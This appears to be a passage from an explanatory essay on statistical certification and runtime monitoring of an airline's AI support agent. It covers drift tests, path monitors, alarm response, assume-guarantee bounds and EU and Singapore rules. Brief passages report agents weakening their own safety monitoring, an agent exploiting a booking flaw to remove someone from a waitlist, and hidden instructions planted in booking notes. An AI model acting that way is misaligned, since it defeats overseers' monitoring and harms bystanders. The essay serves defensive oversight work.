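The simplest way to monitor the mix of tasks is to run an ordinary significance test on recent tasks whenever a new one arrives. But each test has a small risk of a false alarm, and those risks add up. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated forever. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a test with a 5% error rate after every observation in streams of scores from an automatic judge. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

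A sequential likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem. Suppose the certificate assumes that at most 1% of tasks are unexpected, and the airline wants to know if the share rises to 3%. It starts with the number 1. After each task, it multiplies by the probability of that kind of task under the 3% hypothesis, divided by its probability under the 1% hypothesis:

Unexpected task: 3% / 1% = 3

Expected task: 97% / 99% ≈ 0.98

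An unexpected task therefore triples the running product, and an expected one reduces it by about 2%. The airline raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that it will accept. If α is 1%, the threshold is 100.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains tests of this type as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each task. If 1% of tasks are unexpected, the average multiplier is 1% × 3 + 99% × (97/99) = 1, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1%. The airline can therefore check the running product of the multipliers after every task and stop whenever it likes.

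If the share has risen to 3%, the product tends to grow. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, give a simple rule for the delay, which is the logarithm of 1/α divided by the average gain in the logarithm per step. For the airline:

Average gain per task = 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

Delay ≈ ln(100) / 0.0132 ≈ 350 tasks

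The airline handles about 139 tasks an hour, so the alarm comes after about two and a half hours. By then, about ten unexpected tasks have reached the agent, and if 20% of them harm a customer, about two customers have already been harmed. Once the alarm comes, the airline should stop relying on its certificate.

Watching outcomes alone would take longer. Under the same assumptions, the rise from 1% to 3% increases the overall harm rate from about 0.22% to 0.62%. A likelihood-ratio test on harmful outcomes would need about 1,900 tasks, or nearly 14 hours, to detect this increase, and the agent would cause about 12 harms in that time. Detection would take even longer if the airline did not recognise every harm immediately.

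### Changes after a quiet period

The 350-task figure applies only if the share of unexpected tasks rises just as the test begins. The product shrinks during normal traffic, and after a week it would be so small that just getting back to 1 would take about 16,000 tasks, or five days, even if 3% of them were unexpected.

The airline can fix this by acting as if a new test started with every task. It adds 1 to the running total before multiplying by each new ratio, so the total never gets stuck near zero. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, and its guarantee about false alarms is weaker. It no longer limits the chance of ever having one, but *E-detectors* (2022) shows that an alarm threshold of 1/α guarantees an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm.

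A threshold of 100 would then guarantee an average of only 100 tasks before a false alarm, which is less than an hour of traffic. The airline needs a threshold of 100,000 to average at least a month before a false alarm. This raises the delay in detecting a real change to roughly 875 tasks, or about six hours, which is still much shorter than a five-day wait. During that delay, about 26 unexpected tasks arrive and five cause harm.

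### Telling a mild change from a serious one

The airline can keep its certificate after a small change in the mix of tasks, such as cancellations rising from 5% to 6%, by reweighting its test results. WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, adapts to mild changes like this. They designed it for models that predict things such as a patient's risk of sepsis. WATCH scores how far each prediction was from the truth and ranks that score among scores from earlier, trusted cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a run of unusually bad ranks increases the gambler's winnings.

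When the inputs change, WATCH gives more weight to the earlier cases that resemble the new ones. It also runs a second test on the inputs alone. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. For the airline, this would suggest that the agent is getting a new kind of request. If only the main test raises an alarm, the link between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, which would suggest that the agent has become worse at familiar requests.

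On three datasets, with false alarms limited to 1%, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while a method that tracked errors directly took 537 to 803. Prinster and colleagues later found that their general theorem needed an extra assumption, but the theorem still holds for the version they tested. The airline faces a bigger obstacle because WATCH needs the true outcome of each case soon afterwards, and a leak may go undiscovered for weeks.

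The airline also has to decide which change to look for. A monitor that counts tasks outside the four known classes will miss a rise in requests to remove one traveller from somebody else's booking, because those are still cancellations. A monitor that looks for any difference in the text will detect more kinds of change but take longer to detect each one. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns which changes to look for. In one version, a language model reads the incoming text and proposes yes-or-no questions whose answers may have changed. The monitor then bets on the answers in later texts. Because it chooses each bet before seeing the next text, it can keep changing the questions and still control false alarms.

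In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor found a question that captured this change and detected the change sooner than monitors with fixed measures. The guarantee on false alarms becomes exact only as the number of earlier examples grows without limit, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

Zhou and colleagues also studied a real model update at the University of California, San Francisco, where software drafts notes for doctors to edit. The adaptive monitors again detected the change faster than the fixed ones. The questions showed that doctors now made fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary material, and many rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes. Such an alarm shows only that something has changed, so a person still has to find out whether the change is harmful.

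### Checking the agent's path

Baheri and Wei's certificate depends on a range of probabilities for each tool's results. In the airline's case, it allowed for up to 5.3% of look-ups returning a whole passenger list by mistake. Kurečka and colleagues test whether live behaviour still fits such a range. If the fault rate rises to 4%, their monitor should not raise an alarm, because the certificate already allows for that rate. If the rate rises to 10%, a likelihood-ratio test against the 5.3% limit would need about 260 look-ups to detect it.

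The monitor raises an alarm immediately if a call returns a result that is impossible under the model. For example, if the airline has removed the bulk export, a single exported list proves that the removal failed. A monitor that checks each result before the agent's next call could stop the agent from sending that list, a harm that the slower test on the mix of tasks could not prevent.

Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 combinations of a simulated system and a model of it. In the 148 combinations where the model was accurate, false alarms always stayed below the 5% limit. In the others, their main monitor missed the mismatch in 5.0% of the runs where an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities detected it. Two existing methods missed it in 15.8% and 21.5% of those runs. In simulated grid worlds with an unexpected wind, a version that also used the agent's position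 detected nearly twice as many mismatches. An airline would similarly have to choose what to record, such as who made each booking. None of the systems tested was a language-model agent, so the miss rates may not apply to such agents.

### Predicting harm during a task

A monitor can also estimate whether the task in progress is heading for a harmful state. ProbGuard, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *PROBGUARD*, first appeared under the name Pro2Guard. It works as follows:

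1. An engineer chooses yes-or-no facts that describe the situation. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes.
2. ProbGuard records the agent on practice tasks and counts how often each combination of facts leads to each other combination. In one example, 31 of 184 moves from a state with the stove off led to a state with it on, which gives a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard can also add one to the count for every plausible move, so that moves missing from the records don't get a probability of zero.
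3. From these probabilities, it calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state onward.
4. If that chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, which did not use a language model. ProbGuard gave some warning before each of seven traffic violations or collisions. Both the length of the longest warning and the share of safe drives it flagged as dangerous depended on the threshold.

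| Required chance of staying safe | Longest warning | Safe drives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning is useless in practice because a monitor with that setting also flags every safe drive. At the 30% setting, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the event, one of them only a hundredth of a second before.

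Another test applied ProbGuard to a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90%, unsafe runs dropped to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%. Adding a warning to the prompt gave a better balance, with 14.1% of runs unsafe and 47.7% of tasks completed.

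ProbGuard learned each model from only 30 recorded runs. By the researchers' analysis, estimating the risk to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. ProbGuard also doesn't update its records while the agent is in use. Its estimates describe how the agent behaved on the recorded tasks, so an airline can expect them to be least reliable on unexpected tasks.

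*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies a likelihood-ratio test within a single task. A second model scores each of the agent's steps, and the test compares the sequence of scores with those from successful and failed runs. The user sets a limit on the share of successful runs that the test may flag. With a limit of 40% on one set of questions, the test caught 78% of the failures and flagged 31% of the successes. Calibrating it took a few hundred labelled runs. The failures were wrong answers, and the researchers mention detecting unsafe runs only as a possible future use.

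Such error rates would overwhelm an airline's staff because harm is rare. Suppose a monitor catches all 20 harmful tasks in a month and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would have to review about 1,000 harmless tasks to find those 20. Warnings during a task are more useful if the airline limits them to a few dangerous actions, such as sending a message after opening someone else's booking.

### Responding to an alarm

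If nobody responds to an alarm, the harm continues. With 3% of tasks unexpected and 20% of those harmful, the agent causes about 0.8 harms an hour. If an alarm sounds on Friday evening and nobody responds until Monday morning, the agent causes about 50 harms in between. The airline therefore needs to decide in advance who will do what when an alarm sounds, and how quickly.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
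|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | Software | Holds refunds, cancellations and messages to new addresses for approval |
| Within an hour | On-call engineer | Checks the monitor for faults and switches off any tool that the new tasks misuse |
| The same day | Manager responsible for the agent | Suspends the certificate, narrows the deployment scope and sends the new kinds of task to staff |
| Within three days | Reviewers from outside the agent's team | Label the new tasks and a random sample of ordinary ones |
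| Before restrictions end | Whoever issued the certificate | Reviews the new tests, then reissues or withdraws the certificate |

The immediate hold should cover only actions that staff can't undo. If the airline also held every rebooking, staff would have to approve about 70 changes an hour. People who approve that many requests tend to stop reading them, as Anthropic found with its coding agent.

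An airline can restrict the agent without switching it off. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* describes three ways: lowering the agent's level of autonomy, cutting the list of permitted tools, and shortening the time it may work before a checkpoint. If those aren't enough, a person takes over, or the system moves to the safest state it can reach.

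The right response depends on which signal changed. If the path changed but the mix of tasks did not, the agent or one of its tools is probably at fault, and the engineer can restore the version that passed the tests. If the mix changed, reviewers need to learn what customers want. They might find that eight of the ten new requests are about coach transfers during a rail strike.

The airline can then exclude those requests or certify the agent to handle them. To exclude them, it has to show that its admission filter catches them. Its existing test results still cover everything else. To certify the agent for them as a new class, it needs another 3,000 clean tests. At 3% of traffic, that many real requests would take a month to arrive even if they were all of one kind, so staff would probably have to handle these requests until the strike was over. If the airline can neither exclude the new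 tasks nor test them, it should withdraw the certificate.

Some changes call for a new assessment even if no alarm has sounded. Zhao's list includes a new language model and changes to the users, the mix of tasks, the scoring rules or the judge.

### How monitors fail

The test on the mix of tasks depends on accurate labels. Suppose the classifier recognises half of the unexpected tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the expected ones. If the true share of unexpected tasks rises from 1% to 3%, the share it flags rises only from about 1.5% to 2.5%. The delay before the alarm grows from 350 tasks to about 1,700, and about ten harms occur in that time instead of two. The airline also has to use the classifier's normal rate of 1.5% as its baseline, or the limit on false alarms will no longer hold.

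Repeated requests can cause false alarms. Five unexpected tasks in a row multiply the product by 243, enough to take it from 1 past the threshold of 100. The five tasks would be strong evidence if they came from five customers, but they might all come from one customer rephrasing the same request. Counting each customer's request only once a day would prevent most such alarms.

A slow or small change may never trigger the alarm. In the test designed to detect 3%, the product tends to shrink whenever the true share is below about 1.8%. At 1.5%, the agent would cause about 100 extra harms a month, and the test would probably not raise an alarm. The airline can run a second test designed for 1.5% and average the two products, which still keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1%. The combined test detects a rise to 3% in about 400 tasks and a rise to 1.5% in about 4,800 tasks, or a day and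 a half. The airline must also keep comparing live traffic with the 1% in its certificate. If it resets the baseline to recent traffic every week, a gradual rise will always look normal.

Combining all the tasks can hide a problem in one class. In an experiment by Li, quality fell in one topic, on a measure where the cheap automatic judge couldn't detect the fall. A monitor that pooled all the topics missed it, even when a better judge checked 30% of the items, while a monitor with a separate test for each topic detected it. Separate tests each need stronger evidence to raise an alarm, because the airline must divide its false-alarm allowance among them. With four classes, each threshold rises from 100 to 400.

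The classifier or judge may also change, especially if it is a language model that another company updates without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples labelled by people. Since the examples never change, any shift in the scores must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge from one Gemini model to another, this method detected the change in all 60 runs. A conventional change detector, tuned to avoid false alarms, detected it only 8% of the time.

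Fixed examples won't expose a mistake that the judge has made from the start. If the classifier and the agent use the same language model, both may misread the tour leader's request as an ordinary question about a flight. Adding more models may not help, since, as Zhao notes, agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share. The airline needs people to read a random sample of the tasks labelled as expected. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, the airline can be 95% confident that at most 1% of those labels are wrong. That could still leave about 1,000 unexpected tasks a month uncounted, which equals the total assumed in the certificate.

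Finally, the agent may interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. The airline should run its monitor on a separate system that the agent has no permission to change, and treat a gap in the monitor's records as an alarm.

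## Writing the certificate and judging whether it is honest

The airline now has test results, two filters and a monitor, and each works only under certain conditions. To issue a certificate, the airline must combine them into one claim and decide what to tell the people who will rely on it.

### Adding up the conditions

Engineers combine conditional results by means of assume–guarantee contracts. A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee that holds, at least with a stated probability, whenever the assumption does. If *A* is the assumption, then

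P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A holds) + P(A fails)

The last term counts every failure of the assumption as a harm, so the inequality holds however badly the agent behaves when the assumption fails. Before the airline added its filters, the bound was 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%.

The guarantee of one contract can also be the assumption of the next. From its log, the airline concluded that at most 3.3% of incoming tasks are unexpected, provided that future customers resemble past ones. Its admission filter misses at most 24% of the unexpected tasks and rejects about 5% of the expected ones. Its tests bound the rate of harm at 0.105% of expected tasks, after allowing for harms that the grader may have missed. The table shows what happens to 100,000 tasks, a month of traffic, at each of these steps.

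| Step | Expected tasks | Unexpected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Customers ask for | 96,700 | 3,300 |
| The filter admits | 91,865 | 792 |
| May end in harm | 102 | 792 |

In the worst case, 894 of the 92,657 admitted tasks end in harm. That is about 1%, more than nine times the limit for expected tasks. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about the 792 unexpected tasks. Nobody has seen them cause harm, but the airline can't rule it out.

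The chances of error add up too. The 1% depends on four limits: the share of unexpected tasks, the filter's misses, the harms in the tests and the grader's misses. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the airline can claim only 80% confidence in the 1%. For 95% confidence overall, it would need 98.75% confidence in each limit. That would take about 4,400 clean tests instead of 3,000, and more evidence about the log, the filter and the grader.

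### The three-layer proposal

Saddek Bensalem and eight colleagues apply this reasoning to agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May 2026. Their example is a robot that visits residents of a care home. A user layer checks the robot's plan before it sets off, and rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. An operational layer checks whether the robot may act under current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls the robot's movements, and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

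If the three layers do their jobs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three work) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three layers work 99.9%, 99% and 99.9% of the time, all three work at once at least 98.8% of the time, because the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.1% + 1% + 0.1% = 1.2%. This holds even if their failures are correlated, which matters because the layers may all use the same language model.

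The paper's illustrative figures for the robot's three layers are 95%, 90% and 92%, based loosely on published results for similar components. They give a bound of only 77%. If the operational layer drops to 75%, the bound falls to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% brings it back only to 73%. A developer therefore can't make up for one weak layer by perfecting the others.

Bensalem and colleagues also offer a tighter bound, which adds back the chance that two layers fail together. They call it a lower bound, but with their figures it comes to 83.0%, above the exact probability of 82.6%, because it leaves out the 0.4% chance that all three layers fail at once. A developer who used it in a certificate would be claiming too much, so the airline should use the simple sum.

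That sum counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system. This makes sense for the robot if each layer prevents a different kind of harm. In the airline's case, the layers partly back each other up. If the admission filter lets the tour leader's request through, the action filter can still block the message. For a harm that happens only when all three layers fail, the probability can't exceed the smallest of the three failure rates, so the bound is 0.1% instead of 1.2%. The airline shouldn't multiply the three rates, which would give one in 100 million, because a request that gets past one layer may well get past the others.

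### Whether three layers are necessary

Bensalem and colleagues claim that no safe design can have fewer than three separately certified layers, because the information to be checked arrives at three different times. The user's intentions and the rules are known at the start, the state of the surroundings is known only once sensor readings arrive, and the robot's path is known only while it moves. They argue that the check on intentions has to come first because some actions can't be undone. An early check can't cover facts that arrive later, so a design that merges two layers will either omit a check or still contain the missing layer under another name.

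The argument is plausible for a robot but weaker for an airline's agent, because a tool call isn't a continuous movement that a controller must correct many times a second. Software can read the booking record, decide whether the call is allowed and then carry it out or refuse, so one component can serve as both the second and third layers.

The first layer isn't clearly separate either. The paper requires it to decide whether a request is authorised before the agent observes anything, but the airline often can't tell whether a customer may cancel a booking until it has looked up who made it. Looking up a booking changes nothing, so the agent can usually do it before anyone decides whether to allow the cancellation.

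The paper also dismisses worst-case limits on the grounds that they would block nearly all useful work. Baheri and Wei's action filter is a partial counterexample. It kept a worst-case guarantee in a small simulated file system, and the agent it was designed around still finished nearly all its tasks.

No example could refute the three-layer claim if its defenders counted every successful design, including Baheri and Wei's filter, as implicitly containing all three layers. The useful, more modest part of the argument is that different checks need information that arrives at different times, so a certificate should state what the developer checks before the agent starts, what it checks before each call, and what it learns only afterwards.

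### When the assumption starts to fail

An ordinary assume–guarantee contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts that weaken gradually, so that a small departure from the assumption causes at most a proportional loss in the guarantee. To write one, an engineer has to measure the departure. That is possible for a speed or a temperature, but nobody has a good measure of distance between the meanings of two plans. The paper lists this as an open problem.

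The limit based on total variation distance is already a gradual contract for the mix of tasks, because it loosens as the mix changes. But a 1% change in the mix could raise the limit by ten times the harm rate that the airline wanted to certify. With a gradual contract, the airline can work out how much protection it has left after an alarm, but it still needs the alarm and the new tests.

### A sample certificate

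The airline's certificate could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Website support agent, version 4.2, with a fixed language model, instructions, tools and filters |
| Users and tasks | Logged-in customers who ask about flight status, rebooking, refunds or cancellations for their own bookings, in shares of about 50, 30, 15 and 5% |
| Permissions | Look up, change, cancel and refund the customer's own bookings, with refunds up to $200 a booking. Send messages only to addresses that have been on the booking for a week. No passenger lists |
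| Out of scope | Other people's bookings, groups, pets, and requests from other software agents. Staff handle these |
| Harms | An unauthorised cancellation or refund, or one customer's data sent to another person |
| Limit for expected tasks | At most 0.105% end in harm (90% confidence) |
| Limit for all admitted tasks | At most 1% end in harm (80% confidence), as long as no more than 3.3% of incoming tasks are unexpected |
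| Limit for a single unexpected task | None. Assume that it could end in harm |
| Evidence | 6,300 fresh tasks drawn at random, with two harms allowed and one found. The grader caught all 60 planted harms. The admission filter missed 3 of 30 rare kinds of task |
| Known gaps | The log has no Christmas traffic and no strike. The figures do not cover a wave of attacks that hide instructions in booking notes |
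| Enforcement | The admission filter checks each new goal, and the action filter checks each tool call. The agent can change neither |
| Monitoring | A running test should detect a rise in unexpected tasks from 1% to 3% in about six hours if the labels are accurate. Staff also read 300 labelled tasks a month |
| If a condition fails | Software immediately holds refunds, cancellations and messages to new addresses. The responsible manager suspends the certificate the same day |
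| Expiry | Three months after issue, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools, filters or fare rules change |

The three limits are the most important entries, and the airline should print them together. If it puts 0.105% on its home page and the 1% in an appendix, most people will remember only the first figure.

The airline may object that the 1% bound makes its agent look much worse than it is. If 1% of tasks are unexpected, the filter admits a tenth of those, and 20% of the admitted ones end in harm, the agent causes about 40 harms a month, or 0.04% of the tasks it accepts. The airline can publish that figure alongside the bound if it labels the figure an estimate. The present evidence doesn't support a bound below 1%, and a larger test of the admission filter would lower it more than another 3,000 ordinary tasks would.

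Customers won't read any of this before they type a request. They choose the task at the text box, so the airline needs a sentence above it: "This assistant can check, change, cancel or refund your own booking. Our staff will help with anything else."

### The argument behind the certificate

A certificate states an upper bound on how often the agent causes harm, but not why that bound is acceptable. A safety case gives the reasons. It starts with the claim that the system is safe enough for its use, breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

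The airline's main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to handle customers' bookings on its website. The argument would use the test results to cover expected tasks, and the filters, permissions and monitor to cover unexpected ones. Hawkins and colleagues would not accept a case that covered only expected tasks.

The safety case also has to explain why the agent is safe enough. Suppose that the airline's phone staff cause the same harms in 0.05% of tasks. The agent's estimated 0.04% would be slightly better, but its 1% limit doesn't prove that it is as safe as the staff. The airline might still go ahead, because it can reverse most cancellations and compensate the customers. But it can't take back a leaked passport number, so it would need a separate argument about leaks.

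People who write safety cases distinguish claims, which need evidence, from context and assumptions, which they only have to write down. They can treat the condition on tasks as a claim or as context or an assumption. If the airline writes "customers ask for the four listed kinds of task" as context, the case can be worthless even if the rest of the argument is flawless, because nobody has shown that the statement is true.

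The airline should therefore state as a claim that no more than 3.3% of incoming tasks are unexpected. A reviewer can then ask where the number came from, whether the log included a strike, and who would notice if the rate rose. Some assumptions will remain, such as that the next three months will resemble the last three. The airline can list these, monitor each one, and make somebody responsible for responding if it fails.

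### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, like its law on medical devices, starts from what the maker says a product is for. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, based on sales materials and public statements as well as the instructions and technical documents. An airline that advertised an agent as able to "sort out any travel problem" would therefore struggle to argue that its intended purpose was limited to four kinds of task.

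The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Misuse in this sense doesn't require any intent to harm. The tour leader's request would probably count, since people who travel in groups can be expected to ask about the group. So would an overnight batch of requests from a travel-planning agent.

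For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to use what it learns after release to look for other risks. The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the ones it can't remove. It must also give the businesses that deploy the system the information they need. A warning in the terms of use would not be enough if the airline could have switched off the passenger-list export.

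The same article requires tests before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance and suited to the intended purpose. These thresholds resemble the airline's 0.1% limit, but the article doesn't set a number. For misuse, it requires only an evaluation. A provider could therefore have a measured harm rate for expected tasks and a written judgement about the rest.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also cover planned changes, the system's expected lifetime and its maintenance. Much of the sample certificate would fit under these headings. But the instructions are for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. If the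 airline bought its agent from a vendor, the vendor would have to inform the airline, but this article would not require either of them to inform the tour leader.

Few of these duties are in force yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed several of the Act's requirements. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that fall under product safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 as the date for Article 13.

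An ordinary airline support agent may never be subject to the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as stand-alone high-risk uses. A narrow statement of purpose can also shift responsibility to the customer. CEE Legal Matters considers a company that uses a general assistant to screen job applications although the vendor's policy forbids it. The company could take on the duties of a provider, possibly without realising it, because it has changed the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This gives vendors a reason to write a long list of forbidden uses, but whether the list protects anyone depends on whether the vendor also blocks those uses.

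### Who sets the limit

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that the AI Act and similar rules don't set a maximum probability of failure. They propose that a public authority first set this limit and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then have to show by statistical tests that the system meets it. They compare the first step to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate, so engineers can't work it out from the car.

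The second step uses a method called RoMA. It makes small random changes to an input, such as adding glare to a photograph, and each time records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how often the model would give a wrong answer. A second method, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

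The statistical part isn't ready for agents. Levy and Perl acknowledge that scores from language models often fail the bell-curve test when the changes are typing errors. Their only case study is an outline for an emergency braking system, without results from a real vehicle. They give it the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours and propose Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples the test needs. By that formula, a developer would need more than two quintillion (2 × 10¹⁸) samples to certify a failure probability of one in a billion with 99% confidence, even if the system never failed.

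The division of labour is more useful, because a developer that chooses its own scope after seeing the results can leave out whatever went badly. In the airline's first set of figures, cancellations made up 5% of tasks but half of all harms. If the airline excluded cancellations from the certificate but left the agent able to make them, the certified harm rate would fall from 0.020% to about 0.011% without making customers any safer. An authority that had fixed the scope beforehand would not allow this.

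The authority could also choose badly. Levy and Perl note that a poorly defined range of inputs would produce a certificate of compliance with the wrong thing, and that a material change in use would invalidate the certified rate. Few regulators know what an airline's customers type, so a workable compromise might be for the authority to set the harms and the maximum rate, and for the airline to propose the scope and publish it before testing.

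### Testing practice in Singapore

Singapore has begun with guidance on how to test agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a starter kit that the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, released on 14 October 2026. The kit covers the tools an agent used, the information it opened, the decisions it made, any unauthorised actions, and whether permissions and safeguards worked. The agency consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

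An incident cited by the agency's chief executive shows why it matters how an agent completes a task. A user made an ordinary request to book a gym class in Australia, and the agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove somebody else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got into the class might have recorded a success.

AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The airline's work followed roughly the same order. Neither account mentions a maximum harm rate or a required confidence level, so two companies could follow the kit and still make claims of very different strength.

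Singapore also accredits the testers. The first five firms passed checks of their technical ability, operations and finances. Their accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing, so a buyer should check the tester's scope as well as the agent's. The airline would want a firm with experience testing agents that change records, not only chatbots that answer questions.

The draft profiles for financial agents by Hsu and colleagues are more specific about scope, since they require a statement of what the agent may not be used for. An airline could use Singapore's steps to collect the evidence and a profile of this kind to state what the evidence covers.

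### Is a conditional guarantee honest?

Every engineering guarantee has conditions. A bridge has a weight limit, and a lift is safe for a stated number of people. Nobody calls the bridge's engineers dishonest for guaranteeing it only up to that limit. If regulators accepted only promises that held for any possible use, developers would have to stay silent or make promises they couldn't support. Neither would help an airline choose between two agents. A written condition also gives the airline something to enforce and monitor, which a vague assurance of safety does not.

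The comparison with a bridge is imperfect because a lorry driver can read the sign before crossing, while the airline's customers can't see where the agent's scope ends. The agent can also harm people who never chose to use it, such as the other passengers when it sends a passenger list to the tour leader.

People also forget conditions as a claim passes from one person to the next, so a customer can end up believing something false even if nobody lies. For example, the test team reports a harm rate below 0.1% on expected tasks from the spring log, the sales team writes "over 99.9% safe in testing", and the customer sees a badge that reads "certified safe".

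The most serious objection is that the condition can let a developer excuse its own failures by deciding what was in scope after it knows the outcome. If the developer can always say after an incident that the task was not an expected one, no evidence could ever count against the certificate. OpenAI's statement that its forecasts depend on the sampled traffic avoids this problem, because the company compared the forecasts with what happened after release and published the errors.

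These objections don't rule out conditional guarantees, but they do suggest what an honest one needs:

1. Somebody can check the condition before harm occurs. Otherwise, the certificate only helps people to assign blame afterwards.
2. Somebody enforces it. The airline has a filter, a log and staff on call, while the customer has a text box, so the duty should fall on the airline.
3. The scope includes foreseeable departures. The developer doesn't have to certify that the agent can do these tasks, but it does have to show that the agent refuses them, passes them on or handles them safely. It must also fix the scope before it sees the results.
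4. The certificate states what happens outside the scope. If the developer has no figure, it should say so in the same place as the main claim.

Suppose a rival airline buys the same agent, runs the same 6,300 tests, installs no filters and announces that its assistant is "certified 99.9% safe when used as intended".

| Test | Sample certificate | "Certified 99.9% safe when used as intended" |
|---|---|---|
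| Can somebody check the condition before harm? | Mostly. The filter checks each request but may miss up to 24% of unexpected ones | No. The phrase "as intended" doesn't say which tasks it covers |
| Does somebody enforce it? | Yes. Software applies both filters, and a named manager can suspend the certificate | No. The airline relies on its terms of use |
| Does the scope include foreseeable departures? | Partly. Staff handle groups and other people's bookings, but the figures leave out a wave of hidden instructions | No. The airline tested only common requests |
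| Does it state what happens outside the scope? | Yes. It gives 1% for all admitted tasks and no limit for a single unexpected one | No |

The rival's 99.9% could be accurate, since it comes from the same tests. The sample certificate is also flawed, because its figures leave out hidden instructions in booking notes, which are a foreseeable attack. Admitting the omission only partly fixes the problem. The airline ought to test for these attacks before the next renewal.

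The four tests establish only whether a reader can tell what the developer has promised and what happens when the promise no longer applies. Passing them doesn't make an agent safe, since a developer could honestly certify that its agent harms one customer in ten.

If the tour leader obtained the passenger list, the first airline's certificate would require it to count the leak among its harms, find out how the request got past both filters, and suspend the certificate if its conditions had failed. The rival's certificate would allow it to reply that the tour leader had not used the assistant as intended, and to keep the 99.9% figure on its website.
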